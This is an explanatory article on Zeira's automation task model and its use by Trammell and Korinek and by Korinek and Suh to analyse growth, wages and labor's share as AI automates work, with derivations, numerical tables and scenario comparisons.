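# Zeira's automation model in Trammell and Korinek's and Korinek and Suh's economics of AGI

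## What is Zeira's model, and what form of it do the two papers use?

A task model describes production as a combination of many tasks, some of which machines can do and the rest of which need people. Economists use task models to work out how automation affects growth, wages and the division of income between workers and the owners of capital (machines, buildings, computers). Joseph Zeira, an economist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, presented an influential early task model in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998).

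Two recent works apply models derived from Zeira's to artificial intelligence. Philip Trammell, now at Stanford University, and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia surveyed the field in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023). They revised the survey heavily in September 2025 and published it in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026. Korinek and Donghyun Suh developed their own model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), where AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can perform every task humans can perform. For two centuries, output per person in industrial countries has grown at a roughly steady rate, and workers have received a roughly steady fraction of it. Both works examine what happens to growth, wages and that fraction as machines take over all or nearly all work.

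A production function, Y = F(K, L), is a formula for the output Y produced from given amounts of capital K and labor L. The functions in this literature have constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both inputs doubles output. The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit, with the other input held fixed. In a competitive market, the wage w equals the marginal product of labor, because a firm that pays less loses its workers to rivals and a firm that pays more loses money on the last worker it hires. For the same reason, the return on capital, R, equals the marginal product of capital. The labor share, wL/Y, is the fraction of output that workers receive as wages, and the rest goes to the owners of capital.

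The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. If the wage rises by 1% relative to the return on capital, firms raise their ratio of capital to labor by about σ percent. Inputs with σ below 1 are gross complements, so the scarcer one limits output, and adding more of the plentiful one raises output less and less. Inputs with σ above 1 are gross substitutes, and perfect substitutes have an infinite σ. When σ = 1, the production function is Cobb-Douglas, and each input's share of income stays the same however much of it the economy has. Trammell and Korinek take σ between capital and labor today to be no greater than 1.

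### Machines that pay only where wages are high

In 1998, Zeira asked why output per person differs so much, and so persistently, between countries. The question did not concern AI. The innovations in Zeira's model reduce the labor that production needs but raise the capital it needs, so a new machine is not always worth adopting.

Zeira (2006), in *Machines as Engines of Growth*, wrote out the firm's decision. Producers can make a good by hand, with workers and some tools, or with a machine that needs no workers but ties up more capital. They switch to the machine if

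(extra capital the machine needs) / (workers it replaces) ≤ w/R.

Suppose a product takes one worker and 2 units of capital to make by hand, or 6 units of capital to make by machine. The machine uses 4 extra units of capital to save one worker, so firms adopt it only where a worker costs at least four times as much as a unit of capital. Firms facing a ratio of 5 mechanize, while firms facing a ratio of 3 keep working by hand even if they have the same blueprints.

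Only countries with high productivity adopt the machines, because high productivity means high wages. Adoption then raises wages further. When machines make more of some goods, the workers who make the other goods become more valuable, because the final product needs both. Higher wages then make the next, costlier machine worth buying, so an initial gap in productivity widens. In the 2006 paper, Zeira considers two countries that differ only in basic productivity, with capital free to move between them. If one is above a certain productivity threshold and the other below it, the first grows forever and the second gets stuck at a fixed wage. Zeira compares this with Angus Maddison's historical estimates, in which income per person rose by 60% between 1500 and 1820 in Western Europe, its offshoots and Japan, and by 7% in the rest of the world. Those figures fit the model's starting point, a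 gap that existed before industrialization, but they are hardly a test of the mechanism.

The idea predates 1998, and Zeira credits Champernowne and Habakkuk as predecessors. In *Automation and Unemployment* (2018), Nakamura and Zeira call Champernowne's work of the early 1960s the first task-based model. Zeira credits Habakkuk, whom Trammell and Korinek also cite, with the point that rising wages encourage automation.

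Nakamura and Zeira acknowledge two faults in the 1998 model. It implies that the Solow residual, the part of growth not explained by increases in capital and labor, is zero. It also implies that labor's share of income falls to zero in the long run, whereas the actual share has stayed around two thirds, with some decline in recent decades.

### From products to a continuum of tasks

Both papers use a form of Zeira's model that appears in the 2019 chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones. Trammell and Korinek explicitly take it from there. Korinek and Suh say their model is in the spirit of Zeira and of later work by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, and they arrive at the same formula.

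Aghion and colleagues start from a simple version of Zeira's model with σ = 1, and treat Zeira's intermediate goods as tasks. If b is the automatable share, the fraction of tasks that capital can perform, and A is the level of productivity, output comes to

Y = A K^b L^(1−b),

leaving aside a constant. Capital's share of income then equals b, and output per person grows in the long run at g/(1−b), where g is the growth rate of A. With g at 1% a year, an increase in b from one third to one half would lift growth from 1.5% to 2%. On this account two centuries of automation should have pushed up both the growth rate and capital's share. For most of the twentieth century neither moved much in the United States.

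Their remedy was to make the tasks gross complements, with an elasticity of substitution σ below 1. They assumed a continuum of equally important tasks, numbered from 0 to 1. One unit of labor performs one unit of any task, and one unit of capital performs one unit of any automatable task. This gives what they call a "weak link" production function, in which the tasks that lag behind, which are the ones people still do, limit output. As capital accumulates, the output of the automated tasks becomes cheap, but buyers do not want proportionally more of it. Its share of spending therefore shrinks, and labor can keep a substantial share of income even when machines do almost all tasks. The algebra also holds for other values of σ, but the argument about labor's share requires σ below 1.

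Aghion and colleagues also have b rise for reasons outside the model. They considered tying it to research effort, but found that the results would depend on details economists do not know enough about, so they assumed various paths for b and traced the consequences.

This version leaves out much of Zeira's model. Zeira's machines varied widely in cost, and those that could replace a chief executive or an engineer were prohibitively expensive. Here every automatable task costs the same to automate, and workers use no tools. The largest omission is Zeira's mechanism in which high wages lead firms to adopt machines. Here b rises whatever the wage (Trammell and Korinek's 2025 revision brings wage-driven adoption back in a separate model). Part of Zeira's adoption rule still applies, however. If a machine takes one unit of capital for each worker it replaces, and the worker used no tools, Zeira's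 inequality simplifies to 1 ≤ w/R. Firms will use capital on an automatable task only if a worker costs at least as much as a unit of capital.

### The shared production function

Let y(i) be the amount of task i that the economy performs. Output combines the tasks with a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = A [∫ y(i)^((σ−1)/σ) di]^(σ/(σ−1)), with i running from 0 to 1.

Korinek and Suh order the tasks by how complex they are for machines, but for given amounts of capital and labor, only the share of them that can be automated matters. Trammell and Korinek use the same function with A set to 1.

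Assume for the moment that firms put workers only on the tasks that machines cannot do. The automatable tasks are all alike, and each adds less and less to output as firms do more of it, so firms get the most from their capital by spreading it evenly. Each automatable task gets K/b units of capital. By the same reasoning each human-only task gets L/(1−b) units of labor. Putting these amounts into the integral gives

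Y = A [b (K/b)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−b) (L/(1−b))^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

In the first term b appears twice, once as the number of tasks and once in the capital per task. The two combine into b^(1/σ), since 1 − (σ−1)/σ = 1/σ. The same happens with 1−b in the second term, and the result is the production function that both papers share:

Y = A [b^(1/σ) K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−b)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

It remains to check the assumption about where the workers go. Differentiating Y with respect to L gives the wage, and differentiating it with respect to K gives the return on capital. Dividing one by the other leaves

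w/R = [(K/b) / (L/(1−b))]^(1/σ).

The wage exceeds the return on capital exactly when K/b is greater than L/(1−b), that is, when there is more capital per automatable task than labor per human-only task. No firm then wants to use a worker for a task that a cheaper unit of capital could do, so the assumption holds. Aghion and colleagues mention the inequality in footnotes as a technical requirement they assume is met. Trammell and Korinek named it the automation condition, and Korinek and Suh made its failure a central part of their analysis.

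Solving the condition for b gives b < K/(K+L). The threshold depends only on how much capital and labor the economy has. The elasticity σ affects how far wages exceed the return on capital, but not the value of b at which they stop exceeding it.

Below the threshold the economy is in the labor-scarce regime, which Korinek and Suh identify with the experience of the past 200 years. Above it, the formula just derived no longer describes what firms do. Human-only tasks would have more labor than automatable tasks have capital, and a worker would earn less than a unit of capital. Firms would gain by moving some workers into automatable tasks, and would keep doing so until every task had the same total input. Since the tasks together make up a range of length 1, that input is K + L per task. (Korinek and Suh's proof sets capital and labor each equal to K + L in every task; it is their sum that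 has this value.) With y(i) = K + L everywhere, the integral collapses and

Y = A(K + L).

This is the interchangeable regime. One more worker adds A to output, and so does one more unit of capital, so w = R = A. Capital and labor are perfect substitutes at the margin, even though some tasks still need people and even if the tasks are strong complements.

An economy with K = 4 and L = 1 shows both regimes. Its threshold is b = 4/5 = 0.8. The outputs below use σ = 0.5 and A = 1, but the inputs per task are the same for any σ.

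| Automatable share b | Input per automatable task | Input per human-only task | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 (capital) | 2 (labor) | 3.2 |
| 0.8 | 5 (capital) | 5 (labor) | 5 |
| 0.9, if workers stay in human-only tasks | 4.4 (capital) | 10 (labor) | 4.7 |
| 0.9, after workers move | 5 (capital and labor) | 5 (labor) | 5 |

At b = 0.5 capital is plentiful where firms can use it and labor is thin on the ground, and by the formula for w/R a worker earns 16 times as much as a unit of capital. Automating more tasks helps, because it lets the abundant capital spread out and frees workers to concentrate on what is left. At b = 0.8 this gain runs out: every task has 5 units of input, and the two formulas for output agree. (Wages do not simply decline on the way to this point, as Korinek and Suh show.)

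At b = 0.9, output would fall to 4.7 if capital alone did the automatable tasks and all the workers did the remaining tenth. Firms avoid this loss by moving half of the workers back into automatable tasks. The other half supplies 5 units of labor to each human-only task. The workers who move and the 4 units of capital together supply 4.5 units of input, which spread over nine tenths of the tasks is also 5 per task. Output is therefore 5, the same as at b = 0.8, so the additional automation does not raise it.

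If K grew from 4 to 12 with L still at 1, the threshold would rise to about 0.92, and an economy with b = 0.9 would return to the labor-scarce regime. For any fixed b below 1, enough capital per worker restores the automation condition. At b = 1, no human-only tasks remain in which labor could be scarce, so no amount of capital can restore it.

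## What does Trammell and Korinek's survey conclude about partial and full automation?

Trammell and Korinek first released their survey in October 2020 as a working paper of the Global Priorities Institute at the University of Oxford. The October 2023 version, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, has a whole section on task models. In the September 2025 revision, Trammell and Korinek cover the task model in one short subsection, 2.5, where they also question Korinek and Suh's wage estimates. The revision starts from the more general question of whether AI will let capital replace labor easily enough to drive growth on its own. Automating every task is one way this could happen.

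In an interview with Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, Trammell said that task models are less useful than he used to think, partly because doing one task often helps a person do another. For example, someone who has to discuss a subject on a call may prefer to write the email that precedes it themselves, even if an AI system could write it faster.

### Partial automation makes labor more effective

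Automation gives machines more to do, so one might expect it to have the same effect as adding capital. Trammell and Korinek, following Aghion and colleagues, show that with σ below 1 it works like labor-augmenting technology, meaning that it raises output in the way that extra workers would. This is easiest to see with σ = 0.5 and A = 1, when the shared production function becomes

1/Y = b²/K + (1−b)²/L.

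If capital is abundant, the first term is small and output is close to L/(1−b)². Halving the human-only share, 1−b, then makes labor four times as effective, because each remaining human-only task gets twice as many workers and there are half as many such tasks to limit output. Capital becomes less effective because the same machines are spread over more tasks. But as b rises from 0.5 to 1, effective capital, K/b², falls only from 4K to K, while effective labor grows without bound.

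Suppose the human-only share falls by 1% a year, so the automation rate m is 1%. Effective labor then grows by 2% a year. (For other values of σ below 1, the rate is m/(1−σ).) If people save a constant and large enough fraction of output, the economy settles on a path where capital, effective labor and output all grow by 2% a year. Labor's share is constant and positive on this path, so wages also rise by 2% a year.

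The size of that share depends on saving. For example, with a saving rate s of 20%, a capital productivity A of 0.3 and no depreciation (the 2023 version mostly ignores it), capital could grow in the long run by at most sA, or 6% a year, even if every task were automated. With σ = 0.5, capital's long-run share is the growth rate of output divided by sA. At 2% growth, capital receives one third of income and workers two thirds, much as they do now. This fits a view mentioned in the 2023 version, that automation is the process behind two centuries of labor-augmenting progress, in which case advances in AI would continue an old trend.

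Faster automation speeds up growth but leaves workers with a smaller share. At m = 2%, output and wages in the illustration grow by 4% a year and labor's share is one third. At m = 3%, growth reaches its ceiling of 6%, and any faster automation sends labor's share toward zero. Wages can still rise beyond that point. As long as m is below 6%, capital grows faster than the human-only share shrinks, so the automation condition still holds. The 2023 version does not distinguish the 3% and 6% thresholds. It treats saving as either high enough for steady growth with a positive labor share or too low to maintain the automation condition.

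By contrast, when machines get better at the tasks they already do, the effective stock of capital grows. As long as some tasks still need people, capital is not what limits output. If these improvements continue and σ is below 1, capital's share of income falls toward zero.

In the Cobb-Douglas case, where capital's share equals b, a one-time rise in b raises long-run growth, and eventually wages, if capital is also becoming more productive. Otherwise, long-run growth does not change and wages may rise or fall.

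### Full automation lets capital grow on its own

Once capital can perform every task, the economy is permanently in the interchangeable regime, where Y = A(K+L). It also ends up there if some tasks still need people but automation keeps outpacing capital accumulation. Saving adds sA(K+L) to the capital stock each year, so with a constant workforce, K+L grows at the rate sA. This is the full-automation growth rate G, which is 6% in the illustration. Economists call this AK growth because output soon becomes almost proportional to capital.

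A worker and a unit of capital both earn A, so labor's share is L/(K+L), which falls toward zero as capital accumulates. If K = 4 and L = 1 at the start, workers receive 20% of income. After about fifty years of 6% growth, total output has grown twentyfold and workers receive 1% of it, though their wage is unchanged.

If A also keeps rising, growth accelerates. Before full automation, steady technical progress produced steady growth, because output could not grow faster than effective labor. After full automation, A determines how fast capital reproduces itself, so a higher A permanently raises the growth rate. If A grows by 2% a year, a growth rate of 6% rises to 12% after 35 years and 24% after 70. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I growth explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date.

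There would also be more reason to improve machines. When capital outnumbers labor by 99 to 1 and the two do the same work, making machines 1% more productive adds 99 times as much output as making workers 1% more productive. (In the shared production function A multiplies the output of workers as well, so wages would rise along with it. If progress improves only the machines, they would not.)

Trammell and Korinek show that, under standard assumptions, growth still accelerates even if people save less as they grow richer. Savers who earn an interest rate of A choose a consumption growth rate of (A−δ)/η, where δ measures their impatience and η their dislike of uneven consumption over time. If A rises without limit, so does this rate, unless η also rises without limit, and fast enough, as people get richer.

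### Labor's share falls, but wages can go either way

In the 2025 revision, Trammell and Korinek call faster growth and a lower labor share robust consequences of automating production. These results do not depend on the task model. If capital and labor become gross substitutes for any reason, the faster-growing input takes a growing share of income, and machines can multiply much faster than people.

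Trammell and Korinek find one case in which consumption grows quickly and workers still keep a large share of the income from making consumer goods. In this case, machines can build machines without human help, but a Cobb-Douglas function describes how capital and labor make consumer goods. If capital's exponent in that function is one third and the capital stock grows by 30% a year, consumption grows by 10% a year and workers keep two thirds of the income from making consumer goods. This result requires σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, to be exactly 1 in that sector. With σ above 1, labor's share would fall, and with σ below 1, scarce labor would hold consumption back. Trammell and Korinek therefore set the case aside.

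Wages are harder to predict, because a wage is labor's share multiplied by output per worker, and labor's share falls sharply while output per worker grows rapidly. If capital is a gross but imperfect substitute for labor, wages rise, because workers still do something slightly different from machines, and that difference becomes more valuable as machines become abundant. With a fixed workforce and no labor-augmenting progress, the wage is proportional to Y^(1/σ). If σ is 2 and output grows a hundredfold, wages grow tenfold and labor's share falls by 90%.

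If capital and labor are perfect substitutes, output is AK + BL, where K is capital, L is labor, and A and B are their respective productivities. The wage equals B, so it stagnates if B does, however much capital there is and however productive machines become.

Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. Immigrants with the same mix of skills as the natives leave wages unchanged once the economy has built the capital to equip them. If their skills differ, some natives may lose, but the total wages of natives must rise. More generally, if capital and labor are the only inputs, returns to scale are constant, and capital has diminishing returns, then neither extra capital nor an improvement equivalent to it can lower the marginal product of labor. On this argument, technology would never reduce the average wage.

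The 2025 revision has a counterexample, which Trammell and Korinek call labor-depleting technology. There are two ways to produce the same output. Robots can make it alone, at A per unit of capital, or workers can make it with equipment. If z is the fraction of capital that serves as equipment,

Y = A(1−z)K + (zK)^α (BL)^(1−α),

where α is capital's share of income in the sector that employs people. Owners put their capital wherever it earns most. Once robots are good enough to be worth using at all, equipment must earn A as well, or its owners will turn it into robots. This fixes the amount of equipment per effective worker:

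zK/(BL) = (α/A)^(1/(1−α)).

Better robots raise A, so owners withdraw equipment from workers until the remaining equipment is scarce enough to earn the higher return. The wage is proportional to B × A^(−α/(1−α)), which is B/√A when α = 1/3. In that case, if robots become four times as productive, workers keep an eighth of their equipment and their wage halves, although total output rises.

Wages in this model rise only if

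(growth rate of B) > α/(1−α) × (growth rate of A).

With α = 1/3, wages fall unless technology in the sector that employs people (B) improves at least half as fast as the robots (A). Accumulating more capital does not raise wages, because all the additional capital goes into robots. The counterexample requires that robots and workers compete for the same capital. It shows that wages can fall even with constant returns and no scarce land, though nothing in the model implies that A should be expected to grow more than twice as fast as B.

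### Rising wages can make robots worth building

In the models so far, full automation arrives from outside, as a technical advance. The 2025 revision also has a model in which it follows from rising wages, which restores the adoption choice at the center of Zeira's 1998 model. Trammell and Korinek took the idea from Robin Hanson and Hiroaki Sasaki, who had applied it to machines that can do all work. Let θ be the number of workers that one unit of capital replaces when it takes the form of robots, and let T stand for general productivity. Output is

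Y = T (zK)^α (L + θ(1−z)K)^(1−α).

Such robots are possible from the start, but at first nobody builds them. They cost too much compared with hiring people, and capital earns more as equipment. As T rises and capital accumulates, the return on equipment stays roughly constant while the wage climbs. Firms begin to build robots once

K/L > (1/θ) × α/(1−α).

With α = 1/3 and θ = 0.1, the threshold is K/L = 5, and replacing one worker with a robot takes 10 units of capital. At the threshold, the wage is ten times the return on a unit of capital, which matches Zeira's adoption rule. Unlike Zeira's machines, which each made one product, these robots can do any work a person can.

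Past the threshold, capital and labor are perfect substitutes at the margin. The ratio w/R stays at 10, more capital no longer raises wages, and labor's share falls toward zero. Growth accelerates if T keeps rising. The wage is proportional to T/θ^α, so it rises with general productivity (T) but falls as robots improve (θ), even though better robots raise output. With α = 1/3, wages fall if robots improve more than three times as fast as general productivity.

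Robots do not have to get cheaper for this to happen. If capital per worker grows by 2% a year, doubling the cost of a robot delays the threshold by only 35 years. Trammell and Korinek conclude that if machines that can do all work are possible at some cost, rising wages will eventually make them profitable. They therefore expect rapid growth and a plummeting labor share at some point, whether or not current data suggest that it is near, and they doubt that policy could steer technology away from this outcome forever. The argument holds only if wages keep rising until the threshold and θ is above zero for all work, since there would be no threshold if machines could never do some essential task at any price.

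Trammell and Korinek assign no probabilities to their scenarios, but Trammell told Epoch AI that growth ten times as fast as today's was more likely than not in the next five decades.

### Trammell on ownership after full automation

If nearly all income goes to capital, it matters a great deal who owns the capital. Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) argues that in the past, as the rich accumulated capital, the return on capital fell and wages rose, which limited inequality, and that full automation would remove this limit. They put the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person has everything, at 0.42 for income in the United States and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone's capital were equally productive, the income figure would rise to 0.75. They expect it to go higher, because ownership of company shares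 is even more unequal than wealth overall and the rich tend to save more and earn higher returns. Their main remedy is a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries so that owners cannot avoid it by moving their capital abroad.

In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, a 2026 essay for the research organization Forethought, Trammell considered the objection that people may want some services, such as live music, precisely because a human provides them. Suppose that machine-made goods can give a consumer at most 10 units of satisfaction and human services at most 1. Once machine-made goods are abundant enough, doubling their quantity more than halves the value of an additional one. Spending then shifts toward human services, and labor's share of income rises toward 100%. Models with a single output good cannot show this, because anything that makes capital abundant in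 them also makes consumption abundant.

Trammell nevertheless expects labor's share to approach zero, chiefly because inventors will keep finding new things for machines to make. Coca-Cola's original drink had over half of the American soda market in 1940 but has under a fifth today, because most of the market's growth went to new drinks. Human services also take up time that people could spend on better machine-made entertainment. These are arguments by analogy, and Trammell grants that people may keep preferring human athletes to anything machines can offer. In a 2026 conversation with Trammell and Patel, Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, said that economists lack the data on consumer demand needed to judge how strong such preferences are.

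## When do wages rise or collapse in Korinek and Suh's model?

Wages on the way to full automation depend on how fast the automatable share b rises compared with the capital stock. Aghion and colleagues assumed various paths for b, whereas Korinek and Suh derive its path from an assumption about the tasks.

### Tasks ranked by complexity

Korinek and Suh break work into very small tasks that never change. The tasks in O*NET, a database of American occupations, are far too big for their purpose. O*NET counts teaching economics as one task, but it includes planning a lecture, making slides, grading problem sets and noticing from students' faces that they are lost. New jobs recombine these small tasks, so the list of tasks can stay fixed while occupations come and go. Prompt engineering, for example, is a new occupation, but people could define a goal, read a result and decide whether to try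 again long before it existed.

Korinek and Suh prefer to measure a task's complexity by the amount of computation a machine needs to do it, which has little to do with how hard the task feels to a person. A basic computer can add two numbers in one operation, but walking over uneven ground takes a great deal of computation. The task complexity distribution describes how many tasks lie at each level of complexity. Machines can do every task up to some level and none above it, and this level, called the frontier of automation, rises exponentially. Korinek and Suh base this growth on Moore's law, under which chip performance doubles about every two years, and on the computation used to train leading AI systems, which has doubled about every six months.

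If the distribution is bounded, there is a hardest human task, and b = 1 from the date the frontier passes it. The argument for this case is that the human brain has a finite capacity for computation. If the distribution is unbounded, b approaches 1 but never reaches it. For this case Korinek and Suh use a Pareto distribution, in which each doubling of the frontier automates the same fraction of the remaining tasks, so the human-only share shrinks at a constant automation rate m. The thicker the tail of very complex tasks, the lower m is. The assumed tail can be very thick. If the frontier doubles every six months, an m of 1% a year means that each doubling automates only half a percent of the remaining tasks.

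### With capital fixed, wages rise and then fall

Suppose first that b rises while the capital stock stays the same. In the earlier example with K = 4, L = 1, σ = 0.5 and A = 1, the economy changes as follows.

| Automatable share b | Output | Wage | Return on capital | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 1.73 | 1.68 | 0.01 | 97% |
| 0.55 | 3.60 | 2.62 | 0.24 | 73% |
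| 0.7 | 4.71 | 1.99 | 0.68 | 42% |
| 0.8 and above | 5 | 1 | 1 | 20% |

The wage peaks when a little over half of the tasks are automatable. By b = 0.8 it has fallen back to its starting level, although output is five times as high and people are still needed for a fifth of the tasks.

For these values the wage in the labor-scarce regime is

w = [(1−b) Y]².

Automation raises output, Y, because plentiful capital takes over work that scarce labor was doing (the productivity effect). It also shrinks the human-only share of tasks, 1−b, which crowds the same workers into fewer tasks and makes each of them less valuable there (the displacement effect). As b rises from 0 to 0.55, output grows 3.6-fold while the human-only share falls by about half, so the wage rises. As b rises from 0.55 to 0.8, output grows by only 39% while the human-only share falls by more than half, so the wage falls.

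As more tasks are automated, wages must eventually fall. The productivity effect shrinks as capital per automatable task approaches labor per human-only task, and disappears when the two are equal. Meanwhile, each additional automated task is a larger fraction of those left to people. More capital and stronger complementarity delay the wage peak but make the drop steeper. In Korinek and Suh's example with K = 10 and σ = 0.2, the wage rises nearly sevenfold by the time b is a little above 0.8, then loses about 85% of its value before b reaches 0.91.

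Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove a related result for a competitive economy with constant returns to scale. The labor share that maximizes the wage depends only on the ratio of capital to labor. As long as the actual share is above that level, automation raises wages while lowering labor's share, as in the upper rows of the table. They conclude from data on twelve industrialized countries that a falling labor share is more likely to raise wages, which suggests that labor's share in these economies is still above the wage-maximizing level.

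Korinek and Suh start their simulations slightly past the level of automation at which wages peak. They chose starting values of K = 4.6, L = 1 and b = 0.608 so that workers receive about 66% of income. With σ = 0.5 and this much capital, the wage peaks at b = 0.58. If the capital stock stayed at 4.6, further automation would lower wages immediately, though only slightly at first. Any wage increase in the simulations must therefore come from new capital.

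### Automation races capital accumulation

Automation also raises the return on capital, which encourages people to build more of it. The new capital makes labor scarcer again and pushes wages up. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation, and their Proposition 5 sets limits on it.

At one extreme, the capital stock never grows and wages follow the hump. At the other, capital adjusts instantly, so its return never exceeds the minimum that savers require, which is 14% a year in the calibration (4% for impatience and 10% for depreciation). Wages then rise without limit as b approaches 1, from about 1.4 at the start to 13.7 at b = 0.9 and over 1,100 at b = 0.99. The capital stock would have to grow from 4.6 to 89 at b = 0.9 and about 8,900 at b = 0.99, which is far beyond what an economy could achieve in a few years.

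At b = 1 the wage equals A (0.5 in the calibration) in both cases, however much people saved beforehand. A bounded distribution therefore always ends with the wage at A, and saving affects the wage only before that point.

Before that date, wages fall unless capital grows fast enough. At the starting point, the capital stock must grow by 0.4% a year, net of depreciation, if the human-only share shrinks by 1% a year. It must grow by 1.9% a year if machines are on course to take over all remaining tasks in equal steps over 20 years, and by 7.5% a year if they are to do so over five. The required rate then rises, and on the 20-year path an economy that reached b = 0.75 with 6 units of capital would need capital to grow by about 8% a year.

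With an unbounded distribution the race can go on forever, and Proposition 7 describes the long run. The capital stock can grow by at most the full-automation growth rate G. The earlier formula for savers' consumption growth, with depreciation subtracted as well, gives

G = (A − impatience − depreciation) / η = (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.10) / 2 = 18% a year,

where η, the dislike of uneven consumption, is 2. Growth this fast requires people to save 56% of output. With σ = 0.5, wage growth depends on the automation rate as follows.

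| Automation rate m | Long-run wage growth | Long-run output growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% | 18% |
| Above 18% | None: the wage falls to A | 18% |

As in the earlier illustration with a 6% ceiling, wages grow at 2m while capital keeps pace, here up to m = 9%. Between 9% and 18%, capital is the constraint, and wages grow at 2(18% − m), or (G − m)/σ in general, so faster automation slows wage growth. Above 18%, the economy eventually enters the interchangeable regime. Korinek and Suh accordingly write in the abstract of the National Bureau of Economic Research version that wages can rise forever if automation is slow enough. The limit is fast by historical standards, since at m = 17% the human-only share halves about every four years. These are long-run rates, however, and wages can fall for years first while the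 capital stock catches up.

Proposition 7 in Korinek and Suh's March 2024 text appears to contain a slip about the middle range. It has labor's share converging to one, but its growth rates imply that the share goes to zero. At m = 12%, wages grow by 12% a year and output by 18%, with a constant workforce, so labor's share shrinks by about 6% a year. The proof in the appendix also leads to zero, as does the proposition's formula for slower automation, in which labor's share declines as m rises and reaches zero at m = 9%.

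For m = 1%, that formula gives a long-run labor share of 57%. It assumes that people save 56% of output even when the economy grows by only 2% a year. If people chose how much to save, as they do in the simulations, they would save about 40%, so capital would be scarcer and earn a higher return, and labor's share would settle near 40%.

### Four simulations

Korinek and Suh ran the model with four paths for automation. The parameters given above are common to all of them.

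| Scenario | Human-only share | Growth | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Falls by 1% a year, forever | About 2% a year | Rise almost as fast as output |
| AGI in 20 years | Reaches zero in year 20 | Rises to 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| AGI in 5 years | Reaches zero in year 5 | Takes off sooner, to 18% a year | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Falls steeply, then slowly along an endless tail | Not a steady rate | Collapse early, recover from about year 9 |

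The two AGI dates come from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who estimated in May 2023 that AGI might arrive in 5 to 20 years. The dates are assumptions, and the model provides no evidence for either. In *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future* (2023), Korinek gave business as usual and each of the two AGI scenarios a probability above 10%.

The starting values imply an initial wage of about 1.40 and a return on capital of 0.16. After the collapse both equal 0.5, so the wage falls by 64% and the return on capital triples. The collapse begins when the automation condition fails, which happens once b exceeds 0.82 if there are 4.6 units of capital per worker. In the five-year scenario, b reaches that level in 2.7 years, and new capital delays the collapse only a little. In the 20-year scenario, the condition would fail after 11 years with a fixed capital stock, but capital has more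 time to accumulate, so labor's share begins to drop rapidly only around year 14.

Output still increases more than tenfold over the 20 simulated years in the AGI scenarios, according to Korinek (2024) in *The Economics of Transformative AI*. In the model, a single representative household supplies all the labor and owns all the capital, so it becomes much richer while its wage collapses. Someone who lived on wages alone would lose nearly two thirds of their income.

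In the burst scenario, AI quickly automates a large part of all work, but people keep doing some tasks for a very long time, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons. Wages collapse because b has risen too high for the existing capital stock. The economy then grows quickly, and by about year 9 the automation condition holds again. Wages climb above A and keep rising. During the first few years, this scenario is hard to distinguish from AGI in five years by wages alone, so a collapse in wages doesn't prove that full automation has arrived or ever will.

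In all four paths, firms automate a task as soon as machines can do it. Korinek lists reasons why they might take longer, including regulation, the time organizations need to adapt and shortages of chips. Such delays would give capital more time to accumulate. The simulations also leave out scarce natural resources and the automation of research, which Korinek and Suh treat as extensions.

### Today's data do not settle the wage after full automation

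Korinek has since co-written an objection to these wage figures. In the 2025 revision of their survey, Trammell and Korinek dispute that data from today's economy can show how high wages will be once machines can do everything. They accept that wages rise at first, because automation currently works like labor-augmenting technology. (In Korinek and Suh's calibration, this initial rise requires some new capital, as shown above.) They also think it important that wages could fall merely because the process that raised them for centuries speeds up.

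Their argument is easiest to follow with σ = 0.5. Let B be the productivity of labor, and choose units so that the productivity of capital is 1. Today's production function is then

1/Y = 1/K + 1/(BL).

Suppose an economist estimates B from current output, capital and employment. If full automation makes capital and labor perfect substitutes, the function becomes Y = K + BL and the wage is B. But the same data fit

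1/Y = 1/K + a₁/(a₂BL)

equally well for any positive a₁, provided that a₂ = a₁, because the two then cancel. Here a₁ is the weight of labor in production and a₂ rescales its productivity. When the inputs become perfect substitutes, the two numbers multiply instead of canceling. Output is Y = K + a₁a₂BL, and the wage is a₁²B.

With K = 4, L = 1 and B = 1, output today is 0.8 and the wage is 0.64 whatever a₁ is, so we can't determine a₁ by measuring the present economy. Full automation raises the wage to 1 if a₁ = 1 and to 4 if a₁ = 2, but lowers it to 0.25 if a₁ = ½.

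In the task model, the missing information is how much capital it will take to replace a worker in the tasks that people still do. Korinek and Suh first write down separate productivities for labor and capital in each task, then set them all equal to 1 wherever a task is automated. For the remaining tasks nobody can check this, because no machine performs them yet. Suppose that it takes q units of capital to replace one worker in those tasks, and that machines able to do them arrive tomorrow. Workers would then earn q times the return on capital. With σ = 0.5, and with b still standing for the share of tasks automatable today, the wage is

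w = qA / [b + (1−b)√q]².

For q = 1, this gives Korinek and Suh's wage of 0.5, a fall of about two thirds. For q = 4, the wage is 1.03, a fall of about a quarter. For q = 8.8, it is 1.40, so wages do not fall. This last q equals today's ratio of the wage to the return on capital, so it is also the highest q at which firms would use the machines under Zeira's adoption rule.

Growth changes along with the wage. The return on capital is w/q, so at q = 4 it is 0.26 instead of 0.5, and long-run growth is 6% a year instead of 18%. At q = 8.8, growth is only 1%. In this variant, the wage collapse and the growth explosion both come from the assumption that the machines that take over the last human tasks will be very cheap compared with the people who do them now. That may well be true of AI, but it is an assumption about future technology, which a calibration to today's labor share cannot support.

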